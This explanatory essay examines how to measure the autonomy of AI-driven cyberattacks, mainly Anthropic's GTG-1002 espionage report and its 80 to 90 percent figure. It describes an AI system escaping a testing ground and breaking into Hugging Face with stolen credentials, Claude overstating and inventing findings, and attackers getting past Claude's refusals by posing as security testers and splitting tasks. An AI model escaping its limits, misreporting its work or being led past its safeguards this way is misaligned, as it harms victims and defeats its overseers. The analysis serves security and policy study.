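# How to measure how autonomous an AI-driven operation actually was

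## What does it mean to say that an AI carried out an operation?

The autonomy of an AI-driven operation is the extent to which an AI system, rather than the people behind it, did the work and made the choices. This became a practical question in cybersecurity in 2025, when companies began to publish accounts of break-ins in which an AI had done most of the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed a spying campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and put the AI's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 percent. The next summer, the cloud-security firm Sysdig announced that an AI had run the technical side of an extortion attack, JadePuffer, from beginning to end. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) reports both the claim and the firm's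 later qualifications. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran end to end "without a human in the loop".

These announcements describe different things, so their order does not by itself show that attacks became more autonomous. Anthropic gave the share of the work done by AI, Sysdig described who handled the technical steps, and Google described an operation with no person in the loop. An operation could fit Sysdig's description but not Google's.

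### Agents, scaffolds and operators

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it tools that let it act, such as by running commands on a computer or sending messages. The term has no standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows by comparing those of two developers. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The definitions therefore differ in whether they emphasize doing the work or deciding how to do it.

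An agent works in a loop. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the loop into three steps: gather context, take an action, and observe the outcome. An agent trying to get into a server might test a password, read the error message, and look for a configuration file instead.

The scaffold, sometimes called the harness, is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, keeps its records and moves it from one task to the next. In the campaign Anthropic described, the scaffold split the attack into small technical jobs and sent them to separate instances of Claude, so that each job looked legitimate in isolation. A scaffold can also contain decisions that people made in advance. If a programmer writes a rule that the agent must always scan a network before trying to break in, the programmer has made that choice, even if no one is supervising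 the agent when the rule applies.

An operation is a connected series of actions towards one objective, from choosing the target to using the result. The operator is the person or group that sets up and directs the operation.

### The stages of an intrusion

Intrusions into computer networks tend to follow a familiar sequence, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the cyberattack chain. A simplified version, with extortion added at the end, is as follows.

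- Choosing a target: the operator settles on a victim, or on a class of victims.
- Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target's systems and looks for weak points.
- Break-in: the attacker exploits a software flaw, or uses a stolen password, to gain a first foothold.
- Movement inside the network: from the first machine the attacker reaches others, usually collecting more passwords on the way.
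- Taking data: the attacker copies out whatever has value.
- Extortion: the attacker demands money, either to unlock files that ransomware has encrypted or to keep stolen ones private.

Espionage operations have no extortion stage. An attacker who starts from a newly discovered flaw may choose targets later in the sequence.

The list is useful here mainly because people are more involved in some of its steps than in others. In Anthropic's case, people entered the targets and later approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data. In the JadePuffer case, according to Сизов, a person picked the victim and supplied the servers before the agent began. An author who starts at reconnaissance will therefore describe a more autonomous operation than one who starts at the choice of target, even if both get the facts right.

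### Four questions in one word

When someone calls an operation autonomous, they may be answering any of four questions.

- Who carried out the actions? This concerns whoever, or whatever, issued the commands.
- Who made the decisions? At some points there were several ways forward, including giving up, and somebody or something picked one.
- Who set the goal? This concerns the objective that the actions and decisions served.
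- Who was watching, and able to stop it? Both halves count, since a person may see everything and have no means of intervening, or have a stop button and no idea what is going on.

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. The owner of a freight company pays a small criminal crew to obtain a rival's customer list. The crew's technician gives an AI agent the rival's name and starts it at 10 p.m. By morning the logs hold 6,000 commands, all issued by the agent. The agent decides how to search the network, which of several flaws to exploit and which machines to try next. Twice it reaches a decision gate, a point it cannot pass without a person's approval. The technician approves the break-in and, an hour later, refuses a request to enter the payroll server. A second crew member can watch the agent's activity on a screen and cut its connection with a switch, but sleeps from 1 to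 5 a.m.

The agent carried out the actions and made nearly all the decisions, but the technician made the one that everything afterwards depended on. A businessman who never touched a keyboard set the goal, and the second crew member watched the operation for part of the night. A headline writer could accurately report either that AI had hacked a company with no human at the keyboard or that people had controlled the attack at its critical moment.

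Small changes to the story can change one answer without changing the others. Without the two gates, the agent would have made every decision after the start, but the number of commands would hardly have changed. If the crew had instead told the agent to find any company whose data would sell, the crew would still have set the overall objective, but the agent would have chosen the victim.

An operation can also have two goals, one set by people and one the AI arrives at itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. According to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), the system was looking for information it needed to carry out a task. People had set that task, but nobody had asked for the break-in, which the system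 arrived at as a means of completing it. An investigator who records the goal only as "human" or "AI" will miss the most important fact about such a case.

Operations that a person only watches are hard to classify, because specialists disagree about what "human in the loop" covers. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, it means that people review and approve actions before the system executes them. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) uses a wider test, under which a person is a working part of the decision if they could veto it at any point or if they review it later. Without its two gates, the invented operation would have no human in the loop under the narrower definition, because the crew member with the switch approved nothing. Under the wider definition, that crew member would be in the loop, at least while awake. Google's phrase about its November case could therefore be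 true under one definition and false under the other.

The idea that autonomy has several parts also appears outside hacking. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as a continuous property with several dimensions, including self-directedness, self-sufficiency and the setting in which a system works. Self-sufficiency is closer to the question about actions, and self-directedness is closer to the questions about decisions and goals.

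### Automation, autonomy and capability

Counting actions is most misleading when the machine makes no decisions. A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections, and each computer has about 65,000 of them. A port scanner such as Nmap tries each port and records which ones respond. With one typed command, a person can scan every port on a small network of 256 addresses, which takes nearly 17 million probes. The machine performs almost all of the actions, but the person chooses the network, the kind of scan and what to do with the results. Mayoral-Vilches therefore classes Nmap as a manual tool, meaning that a human makes every decision.

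The port scanner is an example of automation because it carries out a fixed procedure without help. Autonomy, in the sense Mayoral-Vilches takes from robotics, requires a system to adapt its actions to situations its designers never explicitly programmed it to handle. An older web scanner crawls a site and flags whatever matches a known pattern. An AI agent can judge which part of the site looks promising, write an attack for it, run the attack and interpret the outcome. The JadePuffer agent got past a failed login in 31 seconds, where a script without a branch for that failure would have stopped.

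Researchers disagree about whether autonomy differs from automation in kind or in degree. Mayoral-Vilches holds that autonomy needs a fundamentally different design. According to *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026), the human-factors researcher David Kaber also rejects treating autonomy as the highest level of automation, and defines it by three conditions: viability, independence and self-governance. Kaber applies the definition by looking at the demands a system makes on its environment, its human partners and the protocol for the task. A port scanner, for example, places heavy demands on its human partner, who has to know what to scan and why.

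Actual attack systems often combine automation and autonomy, which makes the dispute over the two terms less pressing for someone investigating an incident. The system Google found, which its researchers named exploit_agent, compares widely used software before and after each security fix, infers what flaw the fix repaired, drafts an attack and executes it. As Otto describes it, the overall cycle looks automated because it is much like a fixed procedure, but what the models write each time looks autonomous. Two analysts could agree on this description of the parts and still disagree about which term fits the whole system.

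Capability, meaning what a system could do if its operator let it, is also a separate matter. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and they argue that developers can set this independently of how capable the agent is. For example, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent with only a calculator has high autonomy if it is left to process figures in the background all day. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds the same distinction into a scheme for governing agents, which rates what an agent is technically able to do separately from the autonomy its overseers allow.

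An incident report describes what actually happened, which neither rating covers. OpenAI's system did things at Hugging Face that its testing arrangements existed to prevent, so a description of its permitted autonomy would have missed the event. Feng and colleagues' definition needs another adjustment before it can be applied to whole operations. It allows the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent that checked every step with a second agent would count as having low autonomy even if no person took part. For an operation, only human involvement should count.

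Investigators also can't infer an agent's capability from an incident alone. A person may have approved every important step because the operator was cautious or because the agent needed the help. Anthropic found some evidence that the agent needed help in a case involving its own model, Claude. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

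### Who makes the claim, and what depends on it

Claims about autonomous attacks come from parties who see very different parts of the event. Model providers see little beyond what people typed to their own models and what the models did in response; Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. Security firms work from traces on the machines of victims or attackers. Google belongs in both groups because it develops models and also runs a threat-intelligence group and an incident-response unit. Victims have records of what reached their systems, which show actions well but reveal almost nothing about the attacker's goals and approvals. Outside researchers and journalists depend on what the other parties will share, but they can ask questions that an announcement left unanswered. For example, Sysdig's Michael Clark explained in an interview with the news site CyberScoop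 that a person had set up and directed the JadePuffer operation.

Vendors of security tools make similar claims about their own products. XBOW, a company whose AI system topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, advertised it as "fully autonomous" and needing no human input. Mayoral-Vilches points out that the company's security team reviewed the findings before submitting them. The AI may well have searched alone, but people decided which findings to submit.

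The answer matters to defenders partly because it affects how fast attacks can move. An attack that needs a person's approval has to wait for that person, and Bengio and colleagues expect full automation to remove that bottleneck and let attackers work at much greater scale. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in August 2026, up from 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. This rise is weak evidence of autonomy, because people using AI to write attack code faster could also cause it. Defenders also buy AI tools, and a customer who believes an exaggerated claim that a tool needs no supervision may stop supervising it.

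Legal responsibility depends mainly on goals and knowledge. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that to convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Criminals who send an agent to rob a company can face charges even if the agent issued every command. The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because nobody at OpenAI directed it. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that accounts of the incident would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, would not rely on the Act as it now stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in the field, thinks that only the organisation behind the first such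 incident could plead ignorance, because after several incidents no AI company can say it did not know that agents might act like that. On that view, the legal case depends largely on whether anyone was watching the agent and could stop it. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti made the same point to the Associated Press, using the analogy of a tiger whose owner had left the cage unlocked.

Forecasters can find it hard to tell whether the event they predicted has happened. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack. Sysdig announced JadePuffer in July. Google still had not observed such an attack in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Google announced one in November. A bet that the first fully autonomous attack would happen by the end of August 2026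 would have won if the AI had to carry out only the technical steps, but lost if it also had to choose its victim.

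## Where did the figure of 80 to 90 percent come from?

The figure comes from Anthropic's account of a single espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out how far it reached. The attackers, whom Anthropic named GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, later told Congress that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

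### Who did what

The attackers first built a scaffold that ran many instances of Claude Code in groups and connected them to common security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the attackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

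| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Entered the targets and talked Claude into taking part |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and catalogued hundreds of services | Gave the initial direction |
| Finding and testing flaws | Wrote attack code, tested it and reported the results | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
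| Passwords and movement | Collected passwords and certificates, worked out what each one opened, and moved between systems | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| Documentation | Kept running notes on everything it found and did | None listed |

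The notes let one operator take over from another, and Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

Anthropic's descriptions of the fourth phase are slightly inconsistent. Anthropic writes in its general summary that people authorised the use of stolen passwords to move through a network. In the section on the phase itself, it writes that they authorised access only when a system was particularly sensitive, which would have left Claude free to enter the others without asking.

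### The changing wording

The opening summary of the full report puts Claude's share at 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations". A few pages later, the report applies the same percentage to "all tactical work" and attributes 10 to 20 percent of "total effort" to people. In the shorter accompanying post, Anthropic wrote that the attackers used AI to perform 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign", with people needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. In December, Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security in person that the group had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work that previously required humans, while his written statement put the share at 80 to 90 percent of campaign tasks.

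These are different quantities. Tactical work means carrying out an attack, as opposed to choosing its target or deciding whether it should proceed. If people served only in "strategic supervisory roles", as Anthropic wrote, then Claude did all the tactical work and its share should be close to 100 percent. The AI's 80 to 90 percent and the humans' 10 to 20 percent add up to 100 percent only if the total includes supervision. Graham's written statement includes it, describing the remaining 10 to 20 percent as tasks in which people reviewed Claude's output and directed the models. That makes it the most coherent version, but it also counts a network scan and a review of stolen passwords in the same total.

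The version about work that previously required humans depends on how the work was done before. A port scanner's probes, for example, are tactical operations, but they did not require human labour before Claude. An attack made up mostly of scanning could therefore score very high on the first measure and low on this one.

"The campaign" is the broadest of the phrases and, read literally, includes building the scaffold, which people did. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this work was the hardest part of the system and "human intensive".

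Nobody can convert the four to six decision points into a percentage without knowing how many decisions there were in all. The count is also ambiguous, because Anthropic sometimes uses "campaign" for the whole operation and sometimes for the attack on a single target. If the count covers the whole operation, people made four to six critical decisions altogether. If it covers each attack, they could have made up to 180, but only if all 30 attacks had run their full course, which most did not.

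Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, and offered the percentage as an example of this. Counting Claude as ten of eleven workers would give 91 percent, but Anthropic has not said that it reached the figure that way. A team-size estimate mainly describes how much one operator could get done. It would stay the same if the operator had approved twice as many steps, as long as the output did not change.

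Other writers then moved further from the figure's original wording. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), in its letter asking Anthropic to testify, wrote of the "tactical workload". The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in its summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, that Claude executed 80 to 90 percent of "the operation". By June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) had restored the word "tactical" but still treated the case as having settled that the language model "is the attacker, supervised". Anthropic's own post had already dropped "tactical", so the later writers are not solely to blame.

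### What the evidence supports

Anthropic published no counting method. It did not say whether it counted requests, tasks or hours, how it treated failed attempts, or whether the range of 80 to 90 percent reflects uncertainty or differences between targets. Anthropic wrote that an analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirmed the figure, and added an argument about how much data Claude read compared with how much text it wrote.

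At its peak the campaign produced thousands of requests, often several per second. (The post originally had "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later.) No one could keep up that pace by copying commands from a chatbot by hand, which is roughly how Klein says attackers were using Claude in March 2025. But a high tempo shows only that a machine acted, not that it decided what to do, so Anthropic went too far in writing that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". A port scanner works faster still and makes no decisions. The scaffold managed the transitions between phases, so some of the sequence may have followed rules that its programmers had written in advance. Running many instances together also raises the total rate. Twenty agents that each act once every ten seconds produce two requests a second, although a person could keep up with any one of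 them.

The security firm Volexity had handled similar evidence more cautiously a month earlier. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Volexity concluded that another group, suspected of links to China, used language models, based on the group's tempo, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It warned that no single data point could settle the matter. Volexity also made a smaller claim, that the group used AI at all.

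The number of requests shows that the AI did a great deal, but Anthropic can't have derived the published figure simply by counting them. If the campaign involved 6,000 requests, six human decisions would be about 0.1 percent of the total, and even 180 would be only about 3 percent. Anthropic probably estimated something coarser, such as tasks or effort. The number of requests also depends on how the scaffold divides the work. This one split attacks into many small jobs, which inflates the count.

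Anthropic did not explain what it meant by activity patterns. The patterns it has described publicly, which helped it identify the attackers, point to more human presence. Graham testified that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed national holidays. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that needed nobody could have run through the night, so these hours suggest that the agent seldom worked for long while its operators were away. They don't prove that people were watching every step, since an operator might start a job in the morning and return to it before going home.

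Anthropic says that Claude took in large amounts of stolen data and produced little text, and that this "further confirms" the model was analysing the data and not writing explanations for people. This is reasonable evidence that Claude did the reading, but it doesn't show who decided what to look for. An operator who tells an AI to find every administrator password in a database will get the same large input and short answer.

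All four kinds of evidence come from the use of Claude, the only part of the operation that Anthropic could see. Anthropic could use its records to estimate how much of the activity involving Claude was automatic. Estimating people's share of "total effort" would also require knowing how many hours they spent building the scaffold, discussing targets or trying out passwords by hand, which the records would not show.

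### The two tables of hours and minutes

The closest thing to a measurement in the full report is two tables that compare Claude's time with the operator's. In the first, which covers finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude spends one to four hours scanning the target, identifying the flaw, writing and testing an attack, using it to get in and exploring the internal network. The operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation.

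The second table covers the theft of data from a database. Over two to six hours, Claude logs in with stolen credentials, maps the database, extracts password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords), identifies the most powerful accounts, creates a hidden account for later access, downloads the results, sorts them and writes a summary. The operator spends five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

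Anthropic labels both tables as examples and does not connect them to the percentage, so they cannot replace a counting method. They also mix hours of Claude's running time, which may include waiting for a server to respond, with minutes of a person's attention.

The human minutes also look low, given that Claude tended to overstate and invent findings. Graham testified that operators had to spend more time checking as a result, yet the tables list only review and approval as the operator's tasks. If someone also had to test whether the passwords worked, either that took very little time or the tables leave it out.

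The second table contains some evidence of autonomy that the percentage doesn't reflect. It lists creating a hidden account among Claude's autonomous actions, with no separate approval. This is a serious step, because the account preserves the intruder's access after the original flaw is fixed, and the victim could discover it. An operator may have asked for such accounts in the original instructions, but if not, Claude made a decision that mattered more than hundreds of its scans.

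### The critics and the answers to them

Security researchers objected to Anthropic's report within days, many of them because of what it left out. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers, which other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have reached them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that this one had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it contained no actionable intelligence. An offensive-security specialist who goes by djnn complained that little of it was verifiable, and The Stack pointed out that Anthropic had not named any of the open-source hacking tools involved.

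Klein answered that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has sharing agreements, and did not want to release them to the general public. That partly answers the complaint on behalf of defenders, at least for those who received the indicators. It does little to support the percentage, and publishing the indicators would not have done much more. An indicator such as an address can help a victim confirm that an attack took place, but it can't show whether a person or a model chose the next step.

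Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case, but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated, where the model had hallucinated or how often people had to intervene. She asked for prompts, code samples and failures, which someone outside the company could have used to try to reproduce the estimate.

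Other critics drew on the campaign's results. Murray suggested that Claude's false reports of success might explain why the attackers got into so few of their targets. But an agent can fail while working autonomously, so a low success rate is not evidence of low autonomy. The fabricated findings are more relevant because people had to correct them. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, cited the need for manual correction as a reason to see the case as "advanced automation" under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the autonomy was probably overstated, but he said the hallucinations and the low success rate "ring true". A company that made up a success story for its model would be unlikely to include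 such details, so they can't show that the whole story is false.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe the attackers could make models do what nobody else could. In the same remarks, which appear in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why the models gave them what they wanted 90 percent of the time. His 90 percent is another quantity, how often Claude complied or succeeded, whereas Anthropic had estimated how much of the work Claude did.

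Tentler's broader doubt was common that November. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that researchers had found agents unable to complete multi-step tasks without human input. That doubt soon became harder to maintain. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the December hearing about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human participants in a test on a live network. The study shows that such an agent was possible, but not how GTG-1002's agent behaved.

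Anthropic concedes most of the complaint that the tools were ordinary. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial but that critics who dwelt on this were missing the point, because the AI largely running the orchestration was new. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* likewise calls the case notable, even though the operation's impact was unknown. Mitrokotsa would reply that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. That dispute depends on whether Claude adapted to what it found or followed a preset path, and the November report gave few specifics about this.

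Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, cites the researcher Daniel Card, who calls the affair a marketing stunt. Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in how powerful it looks. But Klein volunteered to CyberScoop that the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic", and that Claude could not move from finding a target's systems to testing them until a person had reviewed the results.

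Anthropic supplied more detail in June 2026, as part of a wider study of banned accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) match GTG-1002's activity to 30 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This is the kind of mapping djnn had said was missing. They describe one intrusion in which Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server, took keys and access tokens from the systems behind it and used them to move across the victim's cloud network. They also report that Claude adjusted its approach when it encountered unexpected infrastructure, such as a system for signing software images. This is better evidence of decision-making than any request rate, because a fixed script would have had no instructions for that situation. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published the log. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we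 learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), gives no percentage for the case and describes Claude as needing human input only "at a few key moments".

The June account also describes one of those moments differently. The November table on the database lists downloading the complete results as the sixth of Claude's autonomous steps. Guru and colleagues write that a person directed the final extraction of the data to the attackers' own machine, although the transfer ran through tools connected to Claude. The two accounts are compatible if the table records what carried out the download and the later account records who ordered it. The theft of the data would then count as Claude's in a tally of actions but as the operator's in a tally of decisions.

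## What is the percentage a percentage of?

To turn a claim such as "80 to 90 percent" into a defined quantity, an investigator has to divide the operation into units, decide how much each unit counts, and credit each one to the AI or to a person. The AI's share, S, is then the weighted sum of its units divided by the weighted sum of all the units:

S = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of unit i, and aᵢ is 1 if the AI did that unit and 0 if a person did. aᵢ could be between 0 and 1 for attack code that an agent wrote and an operator corrected.

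The choice of units and weights largely determines what S measures. If every recorded command has a weight of 1, S is the action share. If each unit's weight is the minutes it took, S is a share of time. If only decisions have weight, thousands of commands drop out of the calculation.

### Commands

Commands are the easiest unit to count, because computers log them automatically, and they show who or what issued them. But their number depends on how efficiently the agent works. If an operation has 900 AI commands and 100 human ones, the AI's share is 90 percent. A more efficient agent might need only 450 commands for the same job, which would lower its share to 450 out of 550, or 82 percent. A less efficient agent that needed 1,900 would have a share of 95 percent. Ranking the three operations by this share would put the one with the least efficient agent first, even though people did the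 same work in each.

The operator's skill also affects the count. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A high action share may therefore mean the operator knew what to ask for.

Whether failed actions are counted also changes the percentage. If 500 of the 900 AI actions failed and none of the human ones did, the AI's share of successful actions would be 400 out of 500, or 80 percent. A measure of who produced the result should leave out the failures, but a measure of who carried out the operation should include them, since an agent that keeps going after a failure without asking for help is showing some independence. Invented findings, which Claude produced in the GTG-1002 campaign, inflate both the AI and human counts, because each one adds an action by the AI and then a check by a person.

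Ordinary tools can distort the figure much more. Anthropic lists network scanners and password crackers among the campaign's core tools, and one command to a scanner can send 65,000 probes. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions above is such a scan and an investigator counts every probe as an action. The AI's share is then 99.8 percent if the agent launched the scanner and 1.4 percent if a person did. Investigators can avoid this distortion by counting each launch as one action and crediting it to whoever gave the command.

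Ordinary software, rather than the model or a person at the keyboard, performs some actions. The GTG-1002 scaffold tracked each attack and combined results from different sessions, but Anthropic's two ranges, 80 to 90 percent for the AI and 10 to 20 percent for people, don't include a separate share for it. An investigator could give such software its own category. Adding its actions to the AI's would credit the model with rules that a programmer wrote.

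### Time and labour

Anthropic's two example tables give enough information to calculate Claude's share of the total time. In the example about exploiting a flaw, Claude ran for one to four hours and the operator worked for two to ten minutes. Claude's share is lowest with the shortest run and the most operator time, at 60 minutes out of 70, or 86 percent. The highest share is 240 minutes out of 242, or 99 percent. In the database example, Claude ran for two to six hours and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes, which gives the same range after rounding.

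Longer runs probably needed longer reviews. Pairing short runs with short reviews and long runs with long reviews narrows the range to 95–97 percent, which is above the 80–90 percent Anthropic published. The operator would have had to spend between 27 minutes and an hour on a four-hour run to bring it down to Anthropic's figure. So either Anthropic's percentage is not a share of time, or people spent more time on the campaign than the tables show.

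A share of time captures how much human attention an operation needed, but its main flaw is that it falls when the model gets faster. With a ten-minute human review, Claude's share would have fallen from 86 to 75 percent if it had finished the one-hour run in 30 minutes. Running agents in parallel can raise the share if machine time is counted. Ten instances running in parallel for an hour use one hour by the clock but ten hours of machine time, so with the same ten-minute review the share is 86 percent by the clock or 98 percent by machine time.

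Weighting each unit by the time a skilled person would have needed removes the effect of the model's speed. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes how AI researchers already measure tasks this way. This measure, human-equivalent labour, also best matches Logan Graham's spoken version of the figure, which was a share of the work that previously required humans.

The agent should be compared with a skilled person who has all the tools that existed before the agent did. Nobody would test 65,000 ports by hand, for example, so a scan should count as the minute or so it takes a person to start a scanner. Even with this comparison, the percentage can be inflated. Claude catalogued hundreds of services on the targets' networks, but a human team might have looked at only the twenty most promising. Counting the time a human would need for all of them would credit Claude with saving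 work that nobody would have done. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this objection about companies, arguing that the "fraction of work done by AIs" doesn't account for how having AIs changes what work a company does.

### Steps, stages and decisions

An investigator without logs can still count the steps or stages in a written account. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 supports at least six such counts.

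| What is counted | Claude's part | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions listed in the exploitation example | 14 of 16 | 88% |
| The same example, with Claude's actions grouped into tasks | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Steps listed in the database example | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| Phases in which Claude did most of the work | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Phases in which people had no listed part | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Decisions at the gates | 0 of 3 | 0% |

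Three of these results fall between 80 and 90 percent. This is weak evidence that Anthropic used any of those three ways of counting, because with this many to try, one or two would probably fall in that range by chance.

The first two rows describe the same hours of work. Anthropic listed Claude's part as 14 actions under five headings, and counting the headings instead of the actions lowers the share by 17 points. Epoch AI met this problem when it listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research. It split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times.

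The rule would also work for attacks. In the database example, Claude parsed the stolen data for intelligence value and then categorised it by sensitivity. These would count as one step, since a model that can do one can generally do the other. The operator's reviewing and approving would still count as two, because an operator might delegate the review long before delegating the final approval.

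Stages are coarser than steps but easier to compare across incidents, since most intrusions follow a similar sequence. However, counting stages gives choosing a target, which may take a minute, the same weight as days of reconnaissance. The rule for crediting a stage matters even more. Claude gets 83 percent if it is credited with every stage in which it did most of the work, but 17 percent if any human involvement disqualifies a stage, because then only writing documentation counts.

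Decisions come closest to what people usually mean by autonomy, but the AI's share in the table is zero partly because the count includes only decisions made at gates. Such a count always gives the AI zero, however much it decides between gates, so an informative count has to include choices that had no gate. If Claude created the hidden database account without being told to, that would be one decision of four, or 25 percent. If every choice of which machine to examine next also counted, Claude's share would approach 100 percent.

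Much of this spread comes from combining different kinds of decision. Anthropic separates planning decisions, about what should be done, from execution decisions, about how to carry it out. It reports that users of Claude Code typically make most of the first kind and leave most of the second to Claude. Decisions in GTG-1002 were split in much the same way, with people choosing the targets and Claude working out which passwords worked on which systems. A single percentage covering both kinds would mostly reflect how many separate decisions the investigator counted in the execution.

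The quality of an AI's decisions is also different from the number it makes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The test is relevant to how many decisions researchers might safely leave to Claude, but it did not measure how many they had left to it.

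### Where the operation begins and ends

Every share also depends on which units are counted as part of the operation. The largest piece of human work in GTG-1002 may have been the scaffold, which Jacob Klein called the hardest part of the system to build. Anthropic has not published how many hours it took, so this example assumes that two programmers spent two weeks on it, or 160 hours in total. It also assumes an intrusion that combines Anthropic's two examples, with Claude running for 6.5 hours and the operator working for about 18 minutes, the midpoints of the ranges.

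Claude's share of the time is 95 percent if the investigator leaves out the 160 hours people spent building the scaffold. Spreading those hours over 30 targets adds more than five human hours to each, and Claude's share falls to 54 percent. If only five intrusions succeeded and the investigator divides the hours among those, it falls to 17 percent.

The same group could reuse its scaffold a month later without building anything more. The second campaign would then score 95 percent, although the agent had not changed and the operators had given it no more freedom. A series of such figures would look like a rise in autonomy. It is safer to start the count at the first action against a target and report the preparation separately.

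The end of an operation is harder to define. GTG-1002 apparently passed its access to other teams, who may have spent weeks inside the victims' networks or reading what Claude had taken. A model provider doesn't see that work, so its estimate of the AI's share is probably too high for the operation as a whole, unless the attackers were also using another company's models.

### Contribution to the outcome

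Someone who asks how much of an attack was due to AI may want to know how much difference the AI made. Adding up units cannot answer that, because what a person adds often depends on what the AI can do, and vice versa. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit in such cases. Each party's share, called its Shapley value, is the average amount by which the result improves when that party joins, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

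With one person and one AI there are only two orders. Write v for the fraction of the result that a party, or both together, would achieve. Then:

Person's value = ½ × v(person) + ½ × [v(both) − v(AI)]

AI's value = ½ × v(AI) + ½ × [v(both) − v(person)]

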